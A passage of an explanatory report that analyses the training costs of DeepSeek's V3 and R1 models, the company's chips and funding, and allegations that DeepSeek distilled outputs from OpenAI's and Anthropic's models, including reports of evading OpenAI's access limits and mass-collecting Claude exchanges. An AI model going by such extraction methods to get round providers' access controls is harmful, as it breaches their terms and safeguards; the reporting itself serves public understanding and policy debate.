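That rate is unremarkable, and Epoch concluded that the stated cost was "if anything high" for such a model. It was harder to explain why the run had taken so long. Epoch attributed this to the traffic between chips that a mixture of experts creates. If all of that traffic had crossed the slower network between servers, just delivering tokens to their experts during prediction would have taken 11 days. Returning the results and repeating the exchange for the adjustment step could have made communication take longer than the whole run did. DeepSeek's countermeasures evidently did not hide all of this delay.

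The calculation depends on DeepSeek's description of the work. Anyone can confirm the model's size by downloading it, but nobody outside the company can confirm how many tokens it trained on, and twice as many would have doubled the cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides weak support for DeepSeek's figures. Using a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, it estimates 13.4 trillion tokens and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. But it applies the rule to all 671 billion parameters, and it is debatable whether the rule holds for a model that uses so few of them at a time.

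Even so, Epoch's best guess, from comparing V3's base model with American ones, was that DeepSeek trailed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic by about six months in software efficiency. This is only an informed guess, because those companies do not publish their training hours, but it is consistent with the release dates. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model people most often compared with V3, came out seven months before V3.

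### What the company spent

In late January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so were presumably H20s, a version for China that is better suited to running models than training them. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and that operating them cost $944 million, but they didn't state what period the operating cost covered.

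These figures are estimates from SemiAnalysis's model of the chip market, and DeepSeek has published no inventory to compare them with. According to the same analysis, DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, its parent hedge fund, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for training and experiments. V3's training run used about a fifth of the estimated H800s for eight weeks.

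The estimates changed as they spread. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) cites SemiAnalysis for a server cost of $1.3 billion, most likely from an earlier version of the analysis. The article's headline presents this as the cost of training the model. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had said in interviews that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s. He corrected this in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), because the reported total also included the weaker H800s and H20s. The distinction also matters legally, because the United States never allowed H100 exports to China. Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must therefore have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules.

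Lambert guessed in Interconnects that the experiments behind V3 had used two to four times as much computation as the final run. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per hour, they would have cost $11 million to $22 million. He based his guess on the practice of other laboratories, where researchers usually test an idea in many small training runs before they risk a large one. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on the recipe for Tülu 3.

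Lambert estimated that DeepSeek cost about $500 million a year to run. Most of that was for computing, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. Salaries for a team the size of V3's 139 technical authors could easily exceed $10 million. He stressed that he didn't know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips and knew little about business costs in China.

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 300, but they hardly contradict one another, because they measure different things:

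| What the money pays for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| Experiments that led to V3 | $11–22 million | Lambert's ratio, at $2 per hour |
| One year of the whole company | about $500 million | Lambert |
| All servers, shared with High-Flyer | about $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

A laboratory repeating V3 from the published recipe would face the cost in the first row plus the cost of its own mistakes, while the last two rows are the relevant ones for an investor who wants to build another DeepSeek. Amodei made the same distinction and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI laboratories.

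### The cost of R1

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated that R1 cost about $1 million on top of V3, while Patel and colleagues suspected a much larger amount. They wrote that the omission was "not an accident" and that disclosing the cost would have revealed that DeepSeek had more chips than its story allowed for.

The answer came in September, in supplementary material to the version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper published in *Nature*:

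| Part of the work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips, a quarter of the V3 cluster, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1. The whole project took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3. Some headlines, such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, then repeated January's mistake with a smaller number. R1 was built on V3's base model, so the comparable figure is their combined cost, about $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds the two costs and notes that rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars.

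Epoch's forecast was about three times too high, which is close for an estimate based on so little information, but two errors had partly canceled out. Epoch had taken its settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper and assumed 65,536 answers per training step, when the actual number was 512. But each answer took about twenty times as much chip time as Epoch had assumed, presumably because answers grew longer and the chips worked less efficiently. As with V3, the stated hours are more than enough for the work DeepSeek describes.

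If the table is accurate, Patel and colleagues were wrong about the final runs, because disclosing a job that used 512 chips would not have exposed a secret fleet. But the table covers only those runs. DeepSeek first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and gives no hours for that work. It also doesn't list failed runs or what it paid the people who rewrote and checked example answers. It has never said how many chips it owns.

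### Newer evidence on chips and money

Since then, the best evidence about DeepSeek's spending has come from its fundraising. The company closed its first outside round in June 2026. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reports that it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that it raised almost $16 billion more in October.

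Chip prices were one reason for the size of the second funding round. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. During the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case the AI boom collapsed.

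DeepSeek is looking for alternatives to Nvidia. Liang Wenfeng told investors that he expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. It is still unclear how many restricted Nvidia chips the company has. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, another SemiAnalysis report, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, but that figure covers the whole country.

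This evidence counts against the idea, popular in January 2025, that cheap training would let a laboratory stay at the frontier on a small budget. Amodei predicted at the time that companies would spend any savings on larger models. The evidence doesn't show what DeepSeek spent in 2024.

### Were the savings exceptional?

Amodei's essay also contains the most detailed argument that V3's cost was not unusual. Amodei held that the field should have expected V3's savings by then. He still called V3 "the real innovation" of the two models and praised its handling of the key-value cache and its use of a mixture of experts. R1 interested him much less, since it essentially replicated o1 and was probably cheap to make once V3 existed.

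He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of about four each year, so a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier should cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, a gap he equated with another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been "totally normal". He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper.

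Compared with Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, the leading open model before it, however, V3 took much less computing to train than Amodei's rate predicts. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which calculate as fast as H800s. V3 did better on most tests with one eleventh of that, and it came out only five months later. At Amodei's rate, costs should fall by a factor of less than two in five months, and by only a factor of four in a full year.

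Meta may have been a weak benchmark. At $2 per chip-hour, Llama's training would have cost about $62 million, probably more than Anthropic spent on Sonnet around the same time. Because Llama is a dense model, it needed about ten times as many operations per token as V3, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. Nearly all of the elevenfold saving therefore came from doing less arithmetic, and each chip did about as much work per hour in both projects. DeepSeek's 8-bit training and careful scheduling seem mainly to have offset the difficulty of training a mixture of experts over slow connections between chips.

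V3 was far cheaper to train than the best open alternative, but its cost advantage over the closed American models was small or nonexistent. The comparison with the closed models relies on the word of Amodei, who runs a competitor, argues for tighter export controls in the same essay, and gave no exact cost for Sonnet. Even SemiAnalysis, which attacked the $6 million story, credited DeepSeek with being first to reach this combination of cost and ability.

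*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes from the Llama comparison that better methods could keep improving models even if the supply of computing power stopped growing. But finding better methods also takes a lot of computing power, as Lambert's account of the experiments shows, and he doubted that V3 would have existed without that computing power. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

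V3's low training cost is mainly evidence that DeepSeek made a contribution, because it shows that the model's techniques worked together at full scale, which small ablations could not establish. It does not show that DeepSeek invented those techniques first, and the largest single saving came from the mixture of experts, which predates DeepSeek. It also does not show that DeepSeek worked independently, since training on answers from a rival's model can save money. Amodei set that possibility aside and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training without question.

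## January 2025 to 2026: the allegation that DeepSeek copied American models

V3's low training cost would be less impressive if part of its ability came from a rival's model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a standard technique. In its classic form, the "student" model learns to match the probabilities that the "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. ChatGPT customers normally see only the text, but a developer can still distill the model by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers, or by having the teacher grade the student's attempts and using the grades as rewards.

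Companies regularly distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek did so openly with R1, using about 800,000 examples to fine-tune six small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after learning from R1's examples, while the same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL instead.

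The dispute is about permission. DeepSeek's license lets anyone train other models on R1's outputs, while OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects when competitors use it to acquire abilities they would otherwise have to develop themselves. Breaking terms like OpenAI's is first of all a breach of contract, and it is less clear whether it is also theft.

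People who say that DeepSeek copied American models may mean any of four things:

- V3's web data contained text written by ChatGPT.
- DeepSeek deliberately fine-tuned V3 or R1 on OpenAI's outputs.
- R1 learned its reasoning from OpenAI's o1.
- DeepSeek extracted outputs from American models to train its later ones.

### ChatGPT's text in V3's training data

Within days of V3's release in December 2024, users noticed that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Many suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but V3 could also have picked up the name from ordinary web pages. By 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT conversations, and a model trained on them learns that an AI assistant usually gives its name as ChatGPT. The mistake suggests that V3's training data included such text, but it doesn't show how the text got there.

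In the R1 supplement, in September 2025, DeepSeek said that V3's base model had trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The model may therefore have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek added that it had not intentionally included OpenAI-generated data in the "cooldown", the final phase of pre-training. Developers often save their best data for this phase because data used then has an unusually large effect on the finished model, so a laboratory that wanted to add a rival's answers would have good reason to do it there.

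DeepSeek thus concedes that V3's training data included some text generated by ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that the model is derivative, since any laboratory that crawled the web after 2022 collected similar pages. But DeepSeek did not disclose how many of these pages were in the data, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much they helped.

### Deliberate fine-tuning on OpenAI's outputs

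The more serious accusation came a week after R1's release, when OpenAI told the *Financial Times* on January 29, 2025, that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. It gave no details. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already spoken of "substantial evidence". Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed people it believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. DeepSeek was then finishing V3 and working on R1.

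In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said in a report that it was highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee quoted OpenAI, which said more specifically that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning outputs from OpenAI's models and had also used the models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI did not publish the records behind this statement.

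According to DeepSeek's V3 report, however, the reasoning examples used for fine-tuning came from an early model in the company's own R1 series. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote most of the other examples, which human annotators then checked. The R1 supplement says DeepSeek also used its own models for supporting work: V3 to judge answers and compare pairs of responses, and V2.5 to write test cases for programming problems. Only one sentence, about rewriting examples in a conversational style, refers to "an LLM" without naming it.

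These descriptions don't settle the matter, because DeepSeek's explicit denials are narrow. Its statement about the cooldown covers only pre-training, and its later statement to the referees at *Nature* covers only reasoning examples. Neither rules out DeepSeek using OpenAI's models to write or grade ordinary chat answers. If it did so for V3, R1 would have been trained on some of that material, because DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data for R1's 200,000 non-reasoning examples.

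Deliberate fine-tuning on OpenAI's outputs is therefore plausible but unproven, and it would explain only part of V3's quality. V3's base model beat Llama-3.1 405B on competition mathematics before any fine-tuning, and DeepSeek could not have got multi-head latent attention or the 8-bit training method from a rival's outputs.

### Did R1 learn its reasoning from o1?

This claim matters most for R1's originality. If DeepSeek had trained R1 to imitate o1's reasoning, the paper's account of how RL produced R1's reasoning would be misleading.

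OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek employees extracted reasoning outputs, and summaries and final answers can also be useful training data. Both points weaken the usual objection that there was nothing to copy because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and showed users only a summary.

A better argument against the allegation is that R1-Zero had no fine-tuning stage in which to imitate o1, yet it was nearly as good at mathematics as the finished R1. Even if DeepSeek had secretly put text from o1 into R1's fine-tuning data, that text would account for little of R1's mathematical ability. But this argument depends on DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1-Zero, and it doesn't address what the base model had already learned from the web.

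The referees at *Nature* raised the question of copying. *Scientific American* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Ohio State researcher Huan Sun found this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

The supplement also contains a control experiment. DeepSeek took Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. This model could not have seen any of o1's outputs. DeepSeek gave it about 10,000 steps of RL and compared the result with Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and with GPT-4o:

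| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | not given |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's fine-tuned version | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after DeepSeek's RL | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The 2025 results are more convincing because the competition took place after Alibaba had released the base model, so the problems could not have been in its training data. The experiment shows that RL can greatly improve mathematical reasoning without any text from o1, but the control model was much smaller than R1-Zero and scored far lower, so it remains unclear whether RL can reach R1-Zero's 77.9% without such text.

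Independent groups also reproduced the effect without reasoning examples from o1. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used RL to teach a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, and all six raised its accuracy sharply.

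Most of these replications share the weakness of having started from Qwen models. Alibaba trained both Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5 partly on synthetic text from its own earlier models, which may have learned from ChatGPT's text. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's base models answer mathematics questions well without any special prompt, which suggests that their training data already included questions paired with answers. The control experiment therefore rules out o1 as a source, but not GPT-4.

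DeepSeek's failed experiments also show how much the starting model matters. DeepSeek first tried RL on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek attributed this to the models' size, but Qwen2-Math-7B was no larger than the dense model and improved a great deal. Alibaba had trained it specifically on mathematics, so a base model's training data probably matters as well as its size. The same applies to V3's base model, and some of the worked reasoning in its training data may have come from OpenAI's models.

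The cleanest evidence on this point comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue's small arithmetic models, which were trained without any web text. RL also extended what these models could do. This shows that RL can have this effect without web text, but models this small can't show how large the effect is in V3.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told *Nature* that he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples. But he said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. He was well placed to judge, since Hugging Face had run its own public project to reproduce R1. Publishing the training data would be the most direct way to settle the question, but DeepSeek has not done so.

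### The allegations about later models

In 2026, the accusations shifted to newer models. On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was using the outputs of American models to train R1's successor and was evading OpenAI's access limits. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that DeepSeek was reportedly about to launch a major new model, presumably V4.

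Anthropic published its own findings on February 23, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers there. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's requests mainly asked Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning, grade answers for use in RL, or give politically acceptable replies to questions that are sensitive in China.

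Anthropic gave more detail than OpenAI, but didn't say when the exchanges took place or which DeepSeek model they helped to train. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1% of the total, and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, but the model's supervised warm-up needed only thousands, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could still be useful.

Some writers have used these disclosures to explain DeepSeek's earlier success. The law and policy journal Just Security cites them in arguing that good engineering cannot fully explain the apparent efficiency of Chinese models. But Anthropic did not connect its findings to V3 or R1, and OpenAI's memo was mainly about R1's successor. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute went further in written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, saying that DeepSeek had created R1 through a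 "distillation attack" and that its own paper described using external data. The paper does mention external data, including web pages, public data sets and competition problems, but it does not say that R1 learned from a rival's reasoning.

In an April 23 memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). His accusation was about the industry in general and was not a finding about R1. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios argued that distilled models can seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In a cable dated the next day, the State Department told diplomats to warn other governments about the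 practice and named DeepSeek, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *US State Dept Orders Global Warning About Alleged AI Thefts by DeepSeek*.

The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to publicly list companies responsible for such extraction and authorize sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. In July, Kratsios said that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation but that he objected to large-scale, covert copying. The case at issue then was Moonshot's alleged copying of Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

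On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the government's most detailed accusation in a joint advisory. It named six Chinese companies and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. This time the accusation covered the older models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek had run an organized distillation campaign since late 2024 and had used the results to train V3 and R1. They also called V3's stated training cost misleading because it excluded the data obtained this way.

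The list of models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted fits this claim poorly. SecureWorld's summary lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, previews of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several variants of GPT-4. All except the GPT-4 variants came out after R1, so they cannot have contributed to the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek released updates of both models under the same names in 2025. The summary does not mention o1, the model that R1 supposedly copied. A campaign that began in late 2024 would have come too late for most of V3's pre-training, though not for its fine-tuning. The advisory therefore adds some support to the claim that DeepSeek fine-tuned on OpenAI's outputs, but almost none to the claim that R1 learned to reason from o1.

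The agencies wrote that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry is right about the technique, but its argument doesn't address the charge that DeepSeek broke its rivals' terms.

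The evidence that DeepSeek collected outputs from American models for its later models is stronger than the evidence about V3 and R1, because OpenAI, Anthropic and US agencies have all described such activity. These sources are not fully independent, since Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and the authorities, and OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with DeepSeek. How much the outputs improved DeepSeek's models is also unknown. The accusations have continued with each new generation of models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (October 2026) covered reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.
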